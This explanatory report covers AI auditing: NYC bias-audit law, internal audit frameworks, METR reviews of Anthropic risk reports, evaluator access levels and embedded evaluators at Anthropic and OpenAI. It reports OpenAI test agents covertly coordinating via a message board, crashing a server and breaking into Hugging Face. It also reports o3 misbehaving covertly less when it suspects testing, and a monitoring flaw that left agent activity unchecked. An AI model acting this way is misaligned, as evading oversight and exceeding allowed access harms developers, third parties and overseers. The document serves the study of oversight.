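The other 373 employers may not all have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools don't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignore the law, because none of them has to publish its reasons. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

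Groves and colleagues interviewed firms that conduct these audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the interviews, the auditors had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law was so open to interpretation that bad actors could choose whichever data looked best. Groves and colleagues also read the public comments on the draft rules and concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the narrow definition of a covered tool.

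In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". Mayuga added that the agency had received no new resources for the job when the law passed, had received few complaints since, and was taking an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

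Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly posted.

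The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. Both reviews therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and neither could measure how many others had used a tool without an audit.

The small number of complaints also proved little. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (They work for DCI, which sells bias audits, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, so both have something to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

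DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mostly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, closer reviews of bias audits and monitoring of the yearly deadline. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had found. Without that work, its claim that non-compliance isn't widespread is hard to credit.

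Enforcement may be getting tougher. A new mayor appointed Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, to run DCWP in 2026. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess their compliance with the rules the agency enforces. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. DCWP also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

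The calculation has stayed the same. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the 2021 law and the 2023 rule. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. More inspectors could lead more employers to publish audits, but those audits could still use pooled data, medians and samples that lack race data for most people.

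### What equal selection rates leave untested

A bias audit doesn't test validity, meaning whether high scorers are better at the job. If a hospital used a tool that picked nurses at random, the tool would still do very well in the audit, because every group would have the same chance of being picked and, with enough applicants, every impact ratio would be close to 1.

Validity matters for fairness too. US law restricts employment practices that put one group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally (known as disparate impact), unless they are sufficiently related to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The hospital's impact ratio could be low for a good reason, such as fewer applicants from one group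 having a required nursing licence, or equally low because the tool marks people down for career breaks that don't affect their work. A low ratio should therefore lead the hospital to find out what the tool is marking people down for.

Burrows also warns that the Trump administration is attacking federal protection against disparate impact. Federal agencies may therefore raise such gaps with employers less often, though applicants can still sue.

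The required calculations omit age and disability. A tool could reject every applicant over 55 and still have perfect ratios if older applicants were spread evenly across the groups being compared. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case that began in 2023, job seekers accuse a large maker of hiring software of discriminating by age and disability as well as race. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) says the suit could have far-reaching consequences. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law, Dunham reports, but has not decided whether its tools discriminated.

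Age would be fairly easy to add to an audit if the employer has dates of birth. Disability is harder, because it covers so many conditions that a single selection rate would mean little, and many applicants won't disclose a disability. A blind nurse and a nurse with a stammer might both do badly in an automated video interview, for different reasons. It would be more useful to have disabled people try the tool and to check that applicants can easily get another form of assessment. Local Law 144 requires employers to explain how to request an alternative, if one is available, but does not require them to offer one.

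The audit also covers only one step in hiring. The law doesn't apply when an employer uses software to search a CV database or invite people to apply, so it wouldn't cover a tool that showed the advert mostly to men. Recruiters also make their own decisions after the tool has selected applicants. If they hire 40 of the 200 applicants from group A who got through and 15 of the 135 from group B, then 10% of A's original applicants got a job and 5% of B's did. The tool's impact ratio is still 0.90, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.50.

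The reverse can also happen if recruiters notice good applicants whom the tool scored too low. The hospital's recruiters can't do this because they never see CVs that scored below 70. Each year, the hospital could have them read 100 randomly chosen rejected CVs without seeing the scores and note which applicants they would have interviewed. It should also count how many people in each group applied, were shortlisted, were interviewed and were hired, to see at which step a gap between groups appears.

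## Internal audit and self-assessment

If a hospital discovers that its CV-screening tool marks down nurses who took career breaks, the hospital can only guess why. The vendor's internal auditors could look up which CVs the engineers trained the tool on and which designs they rejected.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues for internal audits because external auditors usually arrive after launch, and companies often withhold training data and unfinished models from them as trade secrets. Employees can examine both during development and persuade management to drop a product, as Amazon did with its hiring algorithm. But employees also share the company's interests, and the paper, written mostly by people at Google, warns that an internal audit can turn into "reputation management".

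### The five stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit into five stages, each producing documents (the paper calls them artifacts) that a later reader can check. The auditors judge the product against the company's declared principles, such as fairness or privacy.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for, whom it could harm and which principles apply | Product requirements and a statement of principles from the product team; an ethical review and a social impact assessment from the auditors |
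| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and start listing possible failures | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system, interview notes and a first failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist and have missing ones written | A completed checklist, plus descriptions of the model and its data |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results and a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
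| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what should happen | An updated risk analysis, a repair plan written with the engineers, a design history file and a summary report |

In scoping, the CV vendor's auditors would ask nurses, recruiters and engineers whether the vendor should rank nurses by CV at all. They would examine the software very little at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups on the review board because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

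The failure analysis that starts in the mapping stage comes from safety engineering in aerospace and other fields. The auditors list the ways the product could fail and the consequences of each, then use the list to decide what to test first. They interview the engineers because decisions that are sensible on their own can do harm together. For example, one engineer might delete CVs with missing dates from the training data, and another might have the tool give low scores to unfamiliar career patterns. Together, these decisions would penalise career breaks, even though neither engineer intended that.

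Artifact collection can reveal problems before anyone runs a test. One of the paper's two invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The description of its training data shows a reasonable balance of men and women, but about 78% of the people are 45 or younger. The auditors would therefore know to test the booth on older customers.

In the testing stage, they would also try the model on people who smile differently, including some autistic people. In the reflection stage, the company might then decide to retrain the model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the feature. The paper's other example is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Here the company might cancel the project as a result of the audit.

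The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, collects all these records so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. It is probably the most useful document for an outsider because it would include rejected warnings, which a summary report can leave out.

Since both examples are invented, the paper explains how such an audit would work but offers no evidence that it improves products. It also doesn't specify which products to audit or how similar a tool's performance must be across groups. A company with vague principles could pass easily. The vendor can avoid part of this problem by agreeing on a limit before testing, such as the hospital's maximum difference of 10 between the two counts of CV pairs.

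### Who builds, who sets the limits and who checks

An internal audit is more credible if the auditors aren't checking their own decisions. At the CV vendor, engineers would build the tool, a separate risk team would set the limit of 10, and auditors would check whether the engineers had tested the tool properly and the risk team had enforced its limit. The auditors would report to the board, so that a sales director who wanted to launch on Monday couldn't overrule them. Banks call a similar arrangement the three lines of defence.

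Financial auditing also offers a model for auditors' access. Raji and colleagues note that internal financial auditors typically have access to all the information, people and records they need, including those at outside contractors, and that the head of internal audit decides how much evidence is enough. An AI auditor who has to ask the product team for each file is in a much weaker position.

OpenAI has some of these roles. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board sits above this group and can require further safeguards or halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's members are part-time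 and there is no public evidence that it has any dedicated staff. If it has none, it has no auditors to advise it on when to use its powers.

Auditors should also tell the board when the company changes its limits. Anthropic's threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The company may have had good reasons to make the wording more precise, but an auditor who checked the models only against the current threshold would have reported no problem, and the board might never have asked whether the models had crossed the old one.

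### A correct conclusion from a weak survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, gave outsiders an unusually good opportunity to check a self-assessment. One section considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, especially AI research. The fear is that such a model could make AI advance faster than people could manage the risks. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe very low because the model could not yet do the work.

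Anthropic's automated tests were no longer much help in showing whether its model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the highest score on most tasks in one research set. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence only if the score was below 0.6. These results may only mean that the tests had become too easy, but they left Anthropic relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

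The survey asked whether better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic set the threshold at a probability above 50% and reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met it.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with staff and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several weaknesses in the survey:

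- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 0.1%.
- Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, and said afterwards that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of the conversations.
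- The title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model belonged in a higher tier of its safety scheme. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged low estimates.
- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's earlier research had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. (The respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, though their jobs also differed.)

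METR also found a factual error. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person was "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. One answer would hardly have changed the overall result, but "none of the participants" sounded unanimous, and readers of the published report could not have known that it wasn't.

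Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could speed up AI progress enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had described without fully automating research. For example, AI could run all the experiments and write all the code while people still chose the research topics. METR later studied such acceleration directly in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating research in a dangerous field after months of public use. In its May 2026 summary, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Much of the reassuring evidence appeared after the model's release, so it can't justify the confidence Anthropic expressed in February.

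METR published two versions of its review. One covered Anthropic's original report, and the other assumed that the company would correct the description of the missing answer and make clear that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software. The second version still listed the same weaknesses in the survey and the argument. Fixing the survey would be harder than correcting the report's wording, because it would mean asking more people, using neutral wording and letting them answer "less than 1%".

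The review began on 6 March, after Anthropic had published the report, and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it did not, nor did it remove anything from it. People would probably have noticed a veto, because METR was free to say that a review was under way. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review be published, but a reviewer shouldn't need the company's permission.

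### What an earlier review could change

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that Anthropic's evidence was strong enough overall to support the company's conclusion that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low. Anthropic had several kinds of evidence, including ability tests, checks for hidden goals and observations of the model in use.

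METR also received a draft in August 2025, two months before it completed its review. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised the report. METR still thought the model might be able to pursue a hidden goal without revealing it in its written reasoning, though it considered this unlikely.

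The process also uncovered a mistake at Anthropic. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that training had not pressured the model to make its written reasoning look good. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but even people with full access may not look closely until someone asks for evidence.

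METR wanted to compare the company's answers with answers from employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one volunteer before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good and takes few resources.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote the internal critique that METR read. The team and Anthropic's wider technical staff could also see the passages that the company removed from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). An error is more likely to come to light if dozens of knowledgeable colleagues can read the full text and feel free to speak up.

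### Delivering bad news

Companies sometimes miss warnings their own staff have seen. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, which OpenAI repaired before resuming testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The staff had the access that outside auditors ask for, but nobody with enough authority stopped the test in time. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings.

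The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay of models twice, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback. Delays cost the company money, so this is better evidence of the committee's power than a description of its duties. But OpenAI has not disclosed when the committee made the two formal requests, what prompted them or how long the delays lasted. The delays could have prevented a serious mistake or only postponed a release for a few days to complete paperwork.

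Employees who raise problems also need to know what they can safely say, and to whom. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

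The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, and he believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

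OpenAI has not said what information the three researchers shared or which rule each of them broke, so an outsider can't tell who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and safety researchers aren't entitled to give them away. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is accurate. In an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, the three wrote that communications about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They are hardly neutral witnesses, because OpenAI dismissed them. An anonymous staff survey by someone outside the company could test their claim.

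A company can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, what its staff may tell the assessor. It can also give staff a way to report problems anonymously. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the company's safety policy and a ban on retaliation. During the 2025 review, Anthropic told METR that it had received no such reports related to sabotage risks. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring, but it could also mean that staff don't trust the channel.

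### What to ask for before relying on an internal audit

The hospital shouldn't dismiss the vendor's internal audit, since it may be the only source on how the vendor built the tool. It should ask for the design history file as well as the summary, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The file should show that the vendor set its limits before testing and record any later changes to them. If the vendor surveyed its staff, the hospital needs the exact questions and the original answers, including blank ones and any that people changed after talking to a manager.

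The hospital should also find out whom the vendor's auditors report to, who sets their pay, and whether they have ever delayed or stopped a release. A vendor that has released 30 versions without a delay may have excellent engineers, but its auditors may also have no real influence. The hospital could ask for one example of a serious objection the auditors raised and what the vendor did about it.

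The hospital should then check part of the work itself. Once the vendor has confirmed in writing that its engineers may answer freely, the hospital could interview two or three of them without their managers and compare their answers with the file. It could also rerun the test on the 1,000 pairs of CVs and compare its results with the vendor's. If the results match, the hospital has some reason to trust the tests it can't repeat. If they differ, it should ask the vendor to explain why before relying on anything else in the audit.

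## How much an external auditor needs to see

The hospital can rerun the vendor's tests, but an external auditor who has to explain the results needs to see more of the tool and the company behind it. What the vendor shows limits what the auditor can conclude. This table lists five levels of access, each adding to the one above it, with an invented example of what an auditor could find about the CV tool at each level.

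| What the auditor can see | What the auditor could conclude | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The tool scores the same CV lower if it mentions a career break | Why it does so |
| The tool without its safeguards | Hidden text fools the model, and only the vendor's filter stops it | How the model reaches its scores |
| Reasoning traces | The model wrote "possible lack of commitment" before lowering the score | Whether the written reason was the real one |
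| Internals and training data | Most people with career breaks in the training data were marked "reject", and the model learned the pattern | Whether the vendor knew |
| Documents, staff and incident records | An engineer reported the problem in March and a manager released the tool anyway | Anything that nobody recorded or will talk about |

### Outputs and safeguards

An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. A vendor's document about fairness might instead describe what the engineers intended, or an older version of the system. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model, and they expose fewer of the vendor's secrets than deeper access would. The hospital needs only black-box access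 for its test with 1,000 pairs of CVs.

If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus, a tester can't tell whether it knows how. Developers can help testers find out by giving them a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds that such versions could reveal tendencies, such as deception, that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

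### Reasoning traces and internals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The unedited text, called the raw chain of thought, can help an auditor tell a mistake from an attempt to mislead. But a model can leave things out, so this text is only one piece of evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in readable text. Auditors would then lose this level of access even if the company cooperated fully.

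The best-known argument for going further is by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, most audits of leading models relied on outputs alone. White-box access, which includes the model's internal numbers, allows three things that black-box access does not:

- Stronger attacks. A black-box tester has to guess which words will fool the model. With access to the gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output, the tester can calculate promising changes.
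- Explanations. The auditor can examine the model's activations, the values it computes while producing an answer, for signs of what information it is using.
- Further training. The auditor can retrain a copy to see whether a dangerous ability survives beneath the refusals.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access to the code, training data, documentation and internal test results. This helps the auditor decide where to look. If the CV vendor's records show that its engineers struggled with foreign nursing qualifications, the auditor can start there.

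The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access the minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more. That depends on the claim being checked. One repeatable counterexample is enough to refute "no trick works on more than 3 of 300 CVs", and an auditor may well find one with black-box access. A claim that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour is much harder to support with such access, because the auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

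### Documents, staff and incident records

Some problems are in a company's systems rather than its model. During its three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a flaw that questioning Claude would not have revealed: changing one setting caused the company's software to misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, which made the monitoring system much less likely to check that activity. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

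Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Each could happen with the CV tool:

- The auditor tests the vendor's newest product, while small clinics still use a worse one.
- The vendor loosens its filter for hidden text a week after the audit.
- Two products are safe separately but not together. The CV tool might give unclear cases a score of 69 so that a person will check them, while the hospital's scheduling software rejects everyone below 70.
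- The vendor protects its website well but leaves its training data where an intruder could alter it.

An auditor who can read change records and talk to the engineers has a much better chance of noticing these problems.

### What has changed since 2024

In December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading models still had only black-box access, often the same as an ordinary customer's, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few government institutes had tested deeper access.

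In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. Evaluators began working on the companies' premises soon afterwards. Access to model internals remains the rarest kind, though OpenAI has now agreed to let Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting them, analyse its models.

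Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer's own evaluators should have adequate access, including to chains of thought and, where appropriate, activations and gradients. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access unless the developer can show they don't need it. That is a sensible default, because outsiders with less access than the developer's own team can't properly check that team's work.

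### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such access is too late or too narrow.

Some severe risks arise during training and internal use, often long before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so even a perfect test of the finished product could not have prevented the attack. A model that only employees can use might also interfere with the training of its successor.

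An evaluator also needs to see the company's controls. With access only to the model, they can't find out whether the developer monitors it everywhere it runs, or how staff respond to an alarm.

The third reason is that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning is artificial and could affect its behaviour in other ways, but both results suggest that o3 misbehaves less when it considers that it might be in a test. A tester who saw only the outputs might have underestimated the misbehaviour by nearly half.

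An auditor who reads a model's written reasoning can still miss signs that the model recognises a test. Anthropic looked for such signs in its Claude Mythos Preview model and found them at a rate of 0.8% in the written reasoning and 6.5% in the model's internals. When it suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising tests, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. Apollo Research notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 and Meta's report on Muse Spark also describe the models speculating in their written reasoning that they were being tested.

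Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits if companies have to give evaluators access. But the figures on Mythos Preview come from Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to make its own tests look unreliable.

A CV tool is unlikely to detect that it is being tested, but its vendor could recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently. The hospital should ask the auditor to submit the test CVs through the hospital's normal account, mixed in with real applications.

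### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much confidence the auditor's access justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers.

| Level | Information | Confidence | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public material, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly about the properties of a particular system | Recommended as the baseline for advanced AI generally |
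| AAL-2 | More non-public material and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Higher confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check for deliberate concealment | Can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

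The levels also differ in duration, from a fixed-term audit at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues count METR's two-month review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In that review, METR mostly had to trust the company's answers.

Ruling out deception is so difficult because a company could hide a whole model. To be sure it hadn't, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing hardware and what it was running, or a large unannounced training run might go unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and trials that would make the upper two levels possible.

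The scale is useful because it discourages companies from presenting a limited review as a full inspection. But the boundary between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is less clear than it looks, because "more" access and "less" reliance are matters of degree. A buyer who sees "AAL-2" on a report should still check what the auditor saw.

### How long the work takes

Outside reviewers have had from zero to more than 20 working days to test a model before its release. A team with only a few days can run tests it has already built, but if a test has a bug or the model does something unexpected, the team may not have time to write and run a new one. IAPS believes that even Apollo, METR and the US government's evaluators lack the time and access they need.

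An auditor working on site can still depend on the company for the data it sees. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had to ask how the company had put together the data it gave them, and then request a fuller set of the agents' records.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews that can be extended. Continuous assessment suits companies that change their internal systems every week. It would be excessive for the CV tool, where a few weeks of assessment plus a retest after each major update should be enough.

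Brundage and colleagues point out that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, such as the version tested, and to expire when one of them no longer holds.

### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period, with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to host such evaluators.

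Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does and then publish their conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* that they have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools.

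OpenAI chose four assessors with separate tasks, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor and company | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad assessment of risks | Employee-like, for six staff, in what Amodei promised would be a continuing arrangement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
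| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including what its own tests missed | Saved versions of the model, training and test records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many past records |
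| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, with findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results.)

The narrow tasks have some advantages. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and a team may find more by concentrating on one run than by looking briefly at ten. But OpenAI selected the run, and METR can't say much about the others. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it looks more like contract work than an audit because its main readers are the people it is helping.

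METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it hard to distinguish the level of risk from whether the threshold had been crossed.

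### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Critics say the November agreements provide much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That might deter an employee from reporting a manager, especially after three safety researchers were dismissed in October.

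OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to NPR, Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors could use some of its most sensitive research tools and models, including those that matter most for checking its safety claims.

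Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two intend to carry out a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate accord with the White House and did not mention the September pledge. This criticism is fair. The lack of standards is a reason to start small, but Anthropic also lacked them a month earlier and still offered employee-like access. If the 2027 assessment is much broader, the first phase will look like a reasonable pilot. Until then, each OpenAI assessment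 is best judged by its scope, not by the promise.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies have good reason to limit access, because someone who steals an evaluator's password could copy the model, remove its safety controls or plant a hidden weakness. The danger is greatest with white-box access over the internet. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) support looking inside models but say that remote evaluation needs technical safeguards for both the evaluators and the developer's data.

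Bringing evaluators on site reduces this risk, because they can use the company's computers under its supervision. But it also makes them more likely to overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from older fields. In patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and may not take copies. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to the bank's systems. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised. An evaluator bound by a similar rule might be less of a threat to trade secrets than an employee who can leave for a competitor at once.

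Legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that voluntarily lets auditors in may create similar evidence against itself, while a more secretive rival does not. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will largely have to bear this risk, because an audit that could never find anything embarrassing would be worthless.

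Another option is for the auditor to see everything relevant and publish only a conclusion. Apollo Research proposes this for sensitive details of training. This approach protects secrets well, but readers have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's competence and independence matter more.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also have material to protect, such as unpublished test questions. The hospital's contract should therefore require the vendor to delete the hospital's 500 test CVs after the evaluation.

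### Access is not evidence

Even an auditor with access to everything may learn little. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that leading companies have promised evaluators access. Access alone proves nothing about a model, because the auditor still has to decide what evidence would refute the company's claim, run a test that could produce it, and interpret the result.

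In its assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

This objection is a good argument against judging an audit by its access alone, but it doesn't justify giving auditors less access. METR could at least describe the competing interpretations because it had seen the evidence. If it had seen only outputs, it would not have known that the evidence existed.

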